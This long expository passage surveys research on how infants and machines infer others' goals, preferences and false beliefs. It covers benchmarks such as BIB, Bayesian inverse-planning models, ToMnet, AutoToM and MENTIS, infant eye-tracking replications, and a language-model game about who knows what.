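*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns the infant experiments into a standard set of test problems for machines. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. Researchers show a program eight trials that establish how a shape behaves, then a test trial that is either plausible or implausible. They compare how surprising the two versions are to the program.

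The tasks cover five expectations:

- An agent wants a particular object, whatever its location.
- A preference belongs to one agent and doesn't carry over to a newcomer.
- An agent may settle for the other object if a wall blocks the one it prefers.
- It will fetch a key only if it needs to open a barrier.
- It takes an efficient path unless it has behaved inefficiently before.

As in Woodward's study, the implausible ending usually looks more like the earlier trials than the plausible one does, so a program that only matches patterns will tend to misjudge which ending is plausible. The neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not reason like infants. AGENT, a benchmark that Tianmin Shu and colleagues developed at about the same time, also tests reasoning about object goals and efficient movement. They checked it against adults' judgments and included no tasks with several agents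 or with keys and barriers.

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) then compared 11-month-olds with three neural-network models on BIB tasks. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places, and to move efficiently. The networks did not capture these expectations.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) had already described a different kind of program that did much better. It assumes from the start that agents have goals and plan how to reach them, and uses the eight trials to estimate what a particular agent wants and how efficient it is. The networks had to learn all of this from examples. This suggests that learning what to assume was harder than the inference itself. It doesn't show that networks can't learn these assumptions, and the networks tested were tiny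 compared with current models.

More recent tests use vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, showed nine of these models the Frith-Happé animations, in which two triangles drift at random, pursue simple goals such as chasing, or try to influence each other's thoughts, for instance by tricking or coaxing. The models' descriptions of the random and goal-directed clips were close to those of typical adults. This part of the task resembles what infants do. In the clips about thoughts, which require more than that, the models attributed too little intention to the triangles.

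Poor visual perception may contribute to such failures. *BabyVision* (January 2026) found that multimodal models were much worse than people at basic visual tasks that young children can do, such as tracking objects and recognising simple patterns. Later models may do better. A model that loses track of a triangle will misjudge the triangle's intentions however well it reasons about them, so testers should first check that the model can report where everything went.

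Researchers have also used the violation-of-expectation method on world models, networks that learn to predict what happens next in a scene, but mostly to test what they have learned about physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, measures a network's surprise when an object suddenly changes colour or jumps to a random position. In one environment, this happens while an agent is walking towards a goal. The network may well be surprised by the agent's jump without representing the agent's goal. Moving the goal instead of the agent, much as Woodward swapped the toys, would make this a test of goal inference.

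Other researchers keep the planner but use more realistic physics. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) presents SIMPLE, a model that combines inverse planning with a physical simulation, and applies it to animated shapes that push, carry and get in each other's way. The physics matters because the effort an action takes depends on it. An observer who doesn't know that a box is heavy can't tell how hard someone worked to move it.

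### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that without this assumption, an observer can't learn both what an agent wants and how it goes wrong from its behaviour alone.

The agent with the two boxes shows why. It had a 0.88 chance of walking to the far box if that box was worth 10, the near one was worth 5 and β was 1. A second agent might value the far box at 0 and the near box at −1. Once the steps are subtracted, the far box has a utility of −5 and the near one −3, so this agent would be better off with the near box. But if its β is −1, it tends to choose whatever is worse for it. The minus signs cancel, and its chance of walking to the far box is exactly the same, 0.88. If every utility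 is reversed in this way, the two agents behave identically in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them.

An observer who prefers simpler explanations will not necessarily reject silly ones like the second story. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For example, the agent could be perfectly rational and want to do precisely what it does, it could be perfectly anti-rational and want the opposite, or it could want nothing and just behave that way. Describing any of these takes little more than describing the behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with some stable wants and some particular weaknesses, contains more information than her behaviour does, so a preference for simplicity is likely to count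 against it.

In practice, the problem is ordinary weakness rather than anti-rationality. A smoker who has tried to quit lights another cigarette, and a man who meant to go to bed watches another video. The parameter β allows for random mistakes, which average out over many observations, but these mistakes are systematic. An assistant that learns from such behaviour with a fixed, positive β will mistake the habit for a preference, and more data will make it more confident in that error.

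The result rules out learning preferences from behaviour only when simplicity is the sole assumption. Better assumptions might still work, and people do understand each other's weaknesses to some extent, which is a reason to study what infants assume.

### The assumptions infants bring

According to *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016), infants assume that agents are rational, and so expect them to spend no more effort than necessary and to keep acting on the same preferences. When these two expectations conflict, infants expect the agent to follow its preference, at least while the extra effort is small. For example, they still expect an agent to go for its preferred toy when getting it comes to require an extra step or two.

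In the formula, expecting efficiency means assuming that β is positive, which rules out an agent that chooses what is worse for it. Expecting consistency means assuming that the rewards stay the same from one occasion to the next; otherwise, nothing learned on one occasion would apply to another. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people separate costs from rewards by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation only if this one fails. Someone who sees a woman walk to a café would first assume that she wants coffee and is putting up with the walk, rather than that she loves walking and is putting up with the coffee.

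Baillargeon and colleagues review evidence that infants apply these assumptions only to things that show signs of controlling their own actions. In one experiment, five-month-olds saw a box slide back and forth until two objects appeared, and then it went to one of them. The infants expected the box to keep preferring that object. If the box had a long handle that disappeared through the side wall, so that somebody might have been moving it, they expected nothing in particular.

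Other assumptions seem to come from experience. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, tested three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves. In a version of Woodward's experiment, these infants looked at each test event for 22.0 seconds. They may have seen no goal in the reach, or they may have been unsure whether the goal was the toy or the place. When infants of this age first saw an actor reach for the same toy in two different places, they expected her to keep reaching for that toy. When they saw her reach to one place for different toys, they expected her to return to that place. They drew no such conclusion from passive movements. Apparently they already assumed that reaching has some goal and were ready to learn which kind.

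A developer could likewise build in the assumption that agents pursue goals and let the system learn which goals are likely. The 2022 model for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark does roughly this.

Psychologists disagree about some of the other assumptions. If an agent repeatedly reaches for a ball when nothing else is there, this shows that the ball is worth the effort, but not that the agent prefers it to a bear. Baillargeon and colleagues cite experiments in which infants drew this distinction and had no expectation about which toy the agent would choose once the bear appeared. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds did expect the agent to continue with its old goal. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that Woodward's design is also ambiguous, because a hand that always takes the ball may be avoiding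 the bear. Researchers have usually assumed that infants see an attraction to the ball, though the display doesn't distinguish the two.

It isn't certain, either, that infants are thinking about minds. Baillargeon and colleagues believe that infants attribute mental states to others. Csibra argues that infants need only check whether an action is an efficient way to reach its end state, given the surroundings. He calls this the teleological stance, and thinks children start combining goals with other mental states in their second year. The maze version of inverse planning also works without representing beliefs, so a machine that passes every test in this section might still be unable to represent that an agent can be mistaken.

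The infants' assumptions avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by ruling out most of the competing explanations in advance, but they don't prove that the remaining one is right. It usually is right for reaching, walking and climbing, because people are good at these things and make only small mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that utility theory predicts many economic decisions badly. It also does badly at predicting smoking and watching late-night videos. Unfortunately, these are the cases where a person might most want an assistant that can tell her wishes from her habits.

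When infants see an agent that has jumped over nothing from the start, they stop predicting what it will do rather than conclude that it loves jumping. An assistant could likewise become less certain when someone's behaviour looks inefficient for every goal it has considered, and ask her what she wants. In assistance games, a machine helps a person while unsure of her goals, which gives it a reason to ask. Her answer is also behaviour, though, so the assistant can learn from it only by assuming that she knows what she wants and is willing to say so.

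## Keeping track of what others know and falsely believe

The maze version of inverse planning doesn't represent agents' beliefs, so it can't predict where Sally or agent B will look for an object that was moved without their seeing it.

### What a system has to store

A system needs four things to pass a false-belief task: a record of where things actually are, a record of which events each agent perceived, a separate set of beliefs for each agent, and a rule that turns an agent's beliefs and desires into an action. For the Sally-Anne story, the first three fit in a small table.

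| Event | Where the marble is | Who sees the event | Sally's belief | Anne's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in her basket | basket | both | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | both | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to her box | box | Anne | basket | box |
| Sally comes back | box | both | basket | box |

When an agent sees the marble move, the system changes the entry in that agent's column. Otherwise it copies the previous entry down. Sally wants her marble, so the rule for action sends her to the place listed in her own column. The copying step is easy to overlook, but children who fail true-belief tasks may in effect be erasing Sally's column when she comes back instead of copying the entry down.

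Some programs keep such records in epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about who knows and believes what. Mao and colleagues point out that these programs accept only symbols, so a person or a separate perception system must first turn the scene into a list of events and witnesses. This step can be harder than the reasoning that follows. For example, agent A may learn from a log exactly when the file moved but not whether B noticed.

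If A isn't sure what B noticed, the table needs probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that Sally saw the move through the door. She acts on her belief 95% of the time and otherwise opens the other container by mistake. She can reach the basket in two ways, by acting on a false belief or by knowing the truth and slipping:

P(basket) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

An observer who considered only where the marble is would put this probability at 0.05.

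An observer can also use the same numbers to infer from Sally's actions whether she saw the move. If Sally opens the box, either she saw the move and acted on it (0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095) or she missed it and opened the box by mistake (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). The probability that she saw the move is now 0.095 / 0.14, or about 0.68, up from 0.1. In the same way, if B goes straight to the new folder, A can conclude that B probably knows about the move and doesn't need a message.

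### Inferring beliefs and desires together

This calculation assumes that Sally wants her marble. Often an observer has to infer both what someone wants and what she believes from the same few actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that does this, called the Bayesian theory of mind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) described an earlier version.

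The model assumes that an agent does three things in turn:

1. It sees whatever is in its line of sight.
2. It updates its beliefs. For each possible state of the world, its new belief is proportional to its old belief times the probability of seeing what it saw if the world were in that state. States that conflict with what it sees drop to zero. If it sees nothing relevant, its beliefs stay the same.
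3. It plans, usually choosing the action with the highest expected utility. It calculates this utility over the states it believes possible, and each step has a small cost.

The observer reverses these steps with Bayes' rule:

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after looking, D is its desires, P is what it perceives, S is the actual situation, and A is the agent's action. From right to left, the terms give the observer's prior, what the agent would see, what it would then believe, and what it would do. For a longer path, the model repeats the belief update at every step.

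In the experiments, the agent is a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

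A simplified version shows why the observer has to infer the belief and the desire together. Suppose the student prefers either Mexican or Korean food, and believes either that the Mexican truck is in the far spot or that the spot is empty. The table gives his chance of walking past the Korean truck for each combination of preference and belief.

| | Expects the Mexican truck | Expects an empty spot |
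|---|---|---|
| Prefers Mexican | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Prefers Korean | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the four cases were equally likely at first, his walk raises the probability of the top left case from 0.25 to 0.95 / 1.10, or about 0.86. The probability that he expects the Mexican truck rises from 0.50 to 0.91. But if the observer then learns that he prefers Korean food, this probability falls back to 0.50, because his walk is evidence for that belief only if he wants Mexican food.

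In the first experiment, 16 adults watched 73 such scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, 176 adults saw only the path of someone looking for one of three food carts. They knew which carts he preferred and that his two favourites might be closed, and had to work out where each cart stood. In one example, he looks at the north spot, goes on to the west, and returns to the north to eat. People correctly inferred that his favourite was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north.

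Baker and colleagues correlated people's average ratings with the predictions of the full model and of three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Places of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

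The second row gives the results for a model in which the student can't have false beliefs. This model can't match people's ratings of what he believed, and it also matches their ratings of what he wanted less well, since it has to explain his walk around the building some other way.

The rule in the last row uses only which way the student moves, with ten weights fitted to people's ratings, yet it predicts their judgments of his beliefs about as well as the full model does. Its predictions are cruder, though, and mostly fall into two clusters. It also needed 48 new weights for the second experiment, where it did much worse than the full model. The experiment with the hidden carts is therefore better evidence that people reason about what someone has seen.

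The researchers supplied the map, the possible arrangements of trucks, the range of desires and starting beliefs, and the assumption that the agent plans well. The participants were adults, so the results don't show when children can make such inferences or how they learn to make them.

### Learning to predict from examples

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, wanted an observer that would learn how agents behave without a hand-written model of planning. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts:

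- The character net reads an agent's past episodes and summarises them as a list of numbers.
- The mental state net does the same for the current episode so far, taking the agent's character into account.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

The researchers train ToMnet's three parts together on many different agents. In each round, ToMnet is given a few episodes of an agent that may be new to it and predicts what that agent does next. Over many rounds, it learns how agents generally behave and what to look for in a new one.

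In ToMnet's grid version of the Sally-Anne task, the agent's preferred object may swap places with another once the agent reaches its intermediate goal. The agent can see only two squares in every direction. If it sees the swap, it becomes much less likely to turn back towards the old place; otherwise it behaves as though nothing has happened. ToMnet correctly predicted this difference even though it sees the whole grid, and even when its training had included no swaps.

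The limit ToMnet learned on how far agents can see was less sharp than the real one, so it predicted that distant changes would affect agents somewhat even when they couldn't see them. Its success could also be explained more simply. Agents in these grids see nearby things but not distant ones, so a network that had learned only that agents react to nearby changes would make much the same predictions. Moving an object that is close to the agent but behind a closed door would test whether ToMnet had learned more than that.

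At first, ToMnet could not report what an agent believed. Rabinowitz and colleagues added this ability by training the agents to state where they believed each object was, then training ToMnet to predict these statements. They acknowledge that people rarely provide such a complete record of their beliefs. They also left for later the case where the observer sees only part of the scene, as agent A normally does.

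ToMnet therefore needs less knowledge from its builders than the Bayesian model but far more data, and what it learns depends on which agents it observes. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, a network trained on one kind of agent predicted other kinds less accurately. Training on a mixture of two kinds solved this problem for those two kinds.

### Letting a language model set up the problem

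A language model is trained on text about so many situations that it can suggest what a person might believe or want in a scene no programmer planned for, but relying on it for the whole inference is riskier. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds with many agents and finds that models that are good at forecasting aren't reliably good at inferring beliefs. GLM-5.3 was the best of the tested models at forecasting quantities but did worse than chance at inferring traits. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which language models had trouble keeping even their own beliefs up to date in long tasks where they could observe only part of the environment.

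In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the events in a story and proposes a few possible values for each unknown, such as what someone saw, believed or wanted. It also estimates the individual probabilities, such as how likely a person with a given belief would be to take a particular action. *AutoToM* then combines these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

AutoToM also decides which unknowns to include. It starts with as few as it can and gives the result a score:

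score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

Uncertainty here means entropy. For two possible answers, entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693 when they are equally likely. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or goes back to an earlier event.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. AutoToM first uses only her observation and belief as variables and gets a probability of 0.50, because it can't determine whether she saw the damage. The score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes into account that she is using these roses. The probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so it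 accepts the answer.

The threshold is lenient. With two possible answers and three variables, AutoToM can stop when it is only about 67% sure.

On five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly on average, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, answered 63% on its own. When the researchers chose the variables by hand, the average rose only to 83%. But splitting up a problem can introduce new errors. On one test, GPT-4o alone was always right about where an object actually was, while AutoToM was right 93% of the time. Across all the questions on that test, AutoToM scored 88.3%, while a tracker written for the test's fixed sentence patterns scored 98.6%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so AutoToM's advantage over asking the model directly may now be smaller.

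AutoToM answers questions about a story that has already happened. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) adds beliefs to a world model so that it can also predict what people will do next. In one example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A world model that tracks only objects will wrongly predict that she will go to the cabinet. Improving the model's physics can't fix this, because the room looks the same whether or not she saw the move, so the model has to make the same prediction in both cases.

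The program MENTIS uses a language model for each of five stages. It first describes the physical scene and everyone's mental state, then works out what a given person can perceive and infer. Next, it separates each action she might take into a movement and its meaning. For example, "Leave now" may be an order or a joke. It then simulates how each action would change the scene and people's minds, and finally scores the results for physical plausibility, consistency with her mental state and social appropriateness. MENTIS needs no extra training, but someone has to provide the list of possible actions.

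Fei and Zhao tested eight language models on their own collection of stories in text, pictures and video. All eight predicted people's decisions best with the full program and did worse without the mental part, especially in scenes between people. These results support the claim that explicitly modelling mental states helps these models on stories chosen and annotated with such states in mind. They don't establish Fei and Zhao's stronger conclusion that explicit modelling is necessary, because a network like ToMnet might learn to make the same predictions without any explicit record of beliefs.

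The error analysis is more useful to a builder. Replacing the output of individual MENTIS stages with correct answers showed that most of the remaining gap to human performance came from errors in simulating what happens next. MENTIS may correctly identify where the woman thinks her mug is and still misjudge how her belief will change when she opens an empty cupboard.

### How the work grows

When a program knows who saw each event, tracking beliefs takes little computation. Each new event adds a row to the table and each new agent adds a column. Tracking takes more computation when the program is unsure who saw what, because every event an agent might have missed doubles the number of possible histories. Ten such events give 1,024 histories for one agent, and about a billion combinations for three agents whose chances of seeing things depend on one another. The program can often merge these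 combinations. For a single marble, for example, it only needs to track where Sally last saw it.

The number of possible worlds grows quickly. Three carts in three places, two of which may be closed, already give 24 possibilities. The Bayesian model must also compute a plan for every combination of belief and desire it considers. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan under partial observability is intractable in general, though approximate methods can handle some problems with millions of states.

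AutoToM can choose among 30 combinations of variables for each time step, which would give about 590 trillion for a ten-step story. It avoids considering most of them by starting with the last step. In one problem, Mark has looked in a stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether, if he wants salmon, he thinks it is in the microwave. AutoToM needs only the last of the story's 23 steps to answer yes with a probability of 0.998. On the set of questions this problem comes from, the normal method took an average of 31 calls to the language model per question, compared with 117 when using every step, and accuracy was about the same. Even 31 calls may be too many for an agent that has to predict each of a colleague's actions.

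Most of ToMnet's computation happens during training, so it can then predict quickly, but each grid in its experiments held only one agent. Tracking what agents believe about each other's beliefs further multiplies the possibilities.

### When the true explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations being considered. If the true one is missing, the others get its share, and the answer can look as certain as a correct one.

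Suppose Sally walks past both the basket and the box and opens a cupboard. Perhaps Anne told her that the marble was there, but the observer has considered only whether Sally saw the move. If she slips 5% of the time and is then equally likely to open either wrong place, the probability that she opens the cupboard is 0.025 whether or not she saw the move. Her choice therefore isn't evidence either way, and the observer remains 90% sure that she thinks the marble is in the basket. AutoToM's score would not reveal the problem, because it depends on how confident the answer is, not on how well it explains what happened.

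The language model in AutoToM could come up with a hypothesis that isn't on a fixed list, such as that someone had misled Sally. But Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, and that the program can miss a variable that matters. MENTIS has a similar weakness with actions, since it can only choose from those on its list. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem in their first experiment by leaving out the five scenes, of the original 78, in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, but an assistant has to deal with people even when it can't explain their actions.

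As a precaution, the observer can add "none of these" to the list, with a starting probability of, say, 0.05, and assume that in this case Sally might open any of the three places. If she goes to the basket as expected, the probability of "none of these" falls to 0.02. If she opens the cupboard, it rises to 0.41. That is a good time to have the language model propose new explanations, or to ask Sally, because the observer still doesn't know what she is thinking.

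## Fast belief tracking, slow belief reasoning and the control of one's own view

Children under four usually say that Sally will look where the marble really is. Yet in the 2000s, several experiments suggested that infants under two already expect people to act on false beliefs. Some psychologists concluded that people have a fast way of tracking beliefs, which works from infancy, and a slower way of reasoning about them, which takes years to develop. The infant evidence is now much weaker. The distinction is still useful for building agents, because a language model can also choose an action immediately or write out its reasoning first, and the results differ considerably.

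### What infants' looks seemed to show

An early sign of a split between fast belief tracking and slow belief reasoning came from three-year-olds. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, describe a 1994 experiment by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner that used a story about a mouse called Sam. Sam's home had two exits with a container in front of each, and someone had moved his cheese from container A to container B without his knowledge. When young three-year-olds heard that Sam was coming for his cheese, most looked at the exit by container A, but when the experimenter asked where he would come out, they said the exit by container B.

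In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds with the violation-of-expectation method. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes it, an actor left an object in one place, and it moved to another while she was away. Infants looked longer when she searched the new place than when she searched the old one. They may have expected her to act on her outdated belief, or may have had some simpler record of her and the object.

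A long look comes after the event, so it shows surprise rather than prediction. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, therefore used an eye-tracker to see where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. The actor stood behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. In two practice trials, a puppet put a ball in a box, a light came on, a chime sounded, and the actor reached through the window above that box. In the test, a phone rang, the actor turned away, and the puppet left with the ball. Neither box now held the ball, so a child could not pick the right window just by looking toward the ball. Most of the children looked first at the window above the box where the actor should still have expected the ball to be.

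Later attempts did not find this.

| Study | Children tested | Children analysed | First look at the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, 2007 | 36 | 20 | most |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, 2018, first experiment | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, 2018, second experiment | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Kampis and colleagues, 2021 | 160 | 49 | 22 |

The gap between the second and third columns is as important as the last column. The researchers analysed only children who had looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, because the others had shown no sign of predicting anything. In Schuwerk and colleagues' second experiment, 51 of the 78 children failed this check. When the researchers put most of the excluded children back in, 28 of 58 looked at the correct side, about what guessing would produce. Of 54 adults who passed the checks, 36 looked at the correct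 side. The light and chime lasted two seconds in this version instead of one, which may have made the task harder for the children.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, removed most such doubts. Southgate and Csibra were among the researchers, and the team used the original films, changing only the phone to a bell. Of 90 attentive children, only 49 looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, when the actor had seen everything. The method evidently doesn't get two-year-olds to predict actions reliably, so it can't show what they think about beliefs. Kampis and colleagues say their result removes an important piece of evidence that infants have a theory of mind, but doesn't show that they lack one. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, in an online atlas of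 replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 2007 study, all of which failed.

Other methods have had mixed results. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, found that infants even took account of what an agent had been told. Someone moved the agent's ball from a box to a cup in her absence, then told her, "The ball is in the cup!" The infants looked longer if she reached for the box. But in a 2018 review of 65 published and unpublished replications of various methods, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

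### ManyBabies 2

In ManyBabies 2, a group of laboratories then went back to the easier question of whether toddlers' gaze shows that they distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't. The group included researchers who had reported successes and others who had reported failures. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

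*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full study. In an animated film, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of its two exits. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear sees all of this. In the ignorance condition, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel, goes away, and returns only when the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and stays out of sight for four seconds, while an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches.

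| Share of looking time on the exit nearest the mouse | Bear knows | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

These are estimates from the fitted model. The adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers expected the bear to find the mouse in both conditions, and more so when the bear did not know where the mouse was. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the data were 21 times more probable under a model that included a difference between the conditions than under one that did not.

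Toddlers this young may not use what the bear has seen to predict what it will do. Or they may be able to, but the film may have been too demanding, because they had to notice that the bear had gone and come back while also following the mouse from box to box. During the mouse's move, adults looked back and forth between the two animals nearly twice as often as toddlers did, and they did so more often when the bear was watching. The toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the mouse.

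Neither reading explains why the toddlers did the opposite of what the researchers predicted. One suggestion is that they had grown bored in the knowledge condition, which was more like the practice trials. Another is that they understood more than the test was designed to detect, realising that the bear was lost and expecting the mouse to give it a hint so that the game could go on. Nothing in the data directly supports the second explanation, but researchers could test it with a mouse that doesn't want the bear to find it.

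The adult result is also partly unexplained. The ignorant bear had seen neither hiding place, so it should have been equally likely to choose either exit, yet adults looked mostly at the wrong one. They may have used the shortcut that Fabricius and colleagues attribute to preschoolers, which is to assume that anyone who missed the event will get it wrong.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude from ten years of such projects that larger samples have made measurement problems clearer without solving them. A long look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and testing more babies doesn't show which.

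### Two systems, or one that develops

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed the two-systems account in 2009, when the infant results still looked sound. As *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* (Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer, 2022) summarises it, the first system is innate, is present in some other animals, and needs neither language nor executive function. It records where an agent last encountered an object. Apperly and Butterfill call this a registration, and it is much like an entry in Sally's column of the belief table. The second system starts to form at age four or five. It represents beliefs as such, including how a person thinks of the thing she has a belief about.

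The account predicts signature limits, mistakes that the fast system should make at any age. Suppose agent B has orders not to touch the file that Maria edited yesterday, but doesn't know that it is the settings file. A record of which files B has encountered, and where, wrongly predicts that B will leave the settings file alone. B will edit it, because B knows the file under two descriptions and hasn't connected them.

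In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported such a limit with an object that was blue on one side and red on the other. Adults could answer questions about what an observer would take the object to be, but even they didn't look in the right place in time. Kulke and Rakoczy's review covers attempts to replicate this study too, so the limit is no more secure than the rest of the looking evidence. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* suggests a cruder limit, because 16-month-olds seemed to extend one agent's belief to another who had not seen the relevant events, as if they kept one record of beliefs for everyone.

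There are several rival accounts. Alan Leslie and Renée Baillargeon think that infants already understand beliefs, and that the standard task hides this by demanding too much language, memory and self-control. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler agree with Wellman that the concept forms only at around four, but think the three-year-old's wrong answer makes sense. The marble is in the box, which is a good reason to look there, and a three-year-old doesn't yet understand that people act on reasons as they see them. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* (Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy, 2019) set out to test a more sceptical proposal called "submentalizing", which attributes the correct looks to simpler processes, such as attention and memory, that don't involve thinking about minds.

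Moll and colleagues argue that children understand beliefs in practice before they can think about them in theory. They cite a 2009 experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult struggle to open a box that no longer held her toy. If she hadn't seen the toy being moved to another box, they fetched it for her. If she had, they helped her open the empty one. Some later studies partly replicated this result, and others failed to. Moll and colleagues also find the idea of a registration obscure, because a registration can be wrong and yet is said not to represent anything.

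The failed replications are most damaging to the accounts that set out to explain the infants' success, including the two-systems account. Its claim about adults is better supported, because the adults in ManyBabies 2 took account of what the bear had seen although nobody had asked them to. A record of who last saw what takes little computation and can be useful to a machine whether or not infants keep one.

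### Setting aside what one knows

In 2001, Stephanie Carlson and Louis Moses studied which parts of executive function are most closely linked to understanding beliefs. They gave 107 three- and four-year-olds a set of theory-of-mind tests and a set of self-control tests. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. Some self-control tests only required the child to wait, for example for a present. Others required an answer that conflicted with the obvious one, such as saying "day" to a picture of the moon. The conflict tests predicted theory of mind better, as one would expect if children struggle with the Sally task because two answers conflict.

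Executive function could help a child express an understanding she already has, or she could need it to acquire that understanding. If children only had trouble expressing it, removing the conflict should let three-year-olds pass, but in the pooled data of Wellman and colleagues, young three-year-olds still did no better than chance. Schuwerk and colleagues had planned to test the same idea in their first experiment by leaving the ball in the second box in some films and removing it in others. The children failed even when the ball was gone, so the comparison could not test the idea.

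Adults have the concept of belief and still make egocentric errors. Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr showed this in 2003 with an earlier form of the director task that Dumontheil and colleagues gave to teenagers. Each participant first hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a bag. The director didn't know what it was. When she said "move the tape", she meant a cassette that both of them could see. Participants often looked at the bag first, and some tried to move it, even when they believed that the director was mistaken about what it contained. They could have said, if asked, that she didn't know about the roll of tape, but they didn't always use that knowledge in time to interpret her instruction.

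### A game about who knows what

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) looked for a similar gap in language models. The model plays a text game as player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players are in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. The model reads a short account of who puts what where and who leaves or comes back, and learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model may ask another player what is in a container or tell another player what is in one, either with a half-point penalty, or it may pass with no penalty.

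The 26 scenarios form four tasks, each of which mixes situations that call for a message with others in which the model should pass.

| Task | Send a message when | Pass when |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | you must answer, but you left while others stayed, so the contents may have changed | you must answer, and you were there to the end |
| Teammate's knowledge | B must answer and missed a change | B must answer and was there to the end |
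| True or false belief | B left, and the contents are now different | B left, and the contents are still what B saw, or are so again |
| Teammate or opponent | you or B must answer, and the other has the information | the person who must answer, or who has the information, is an opponent |

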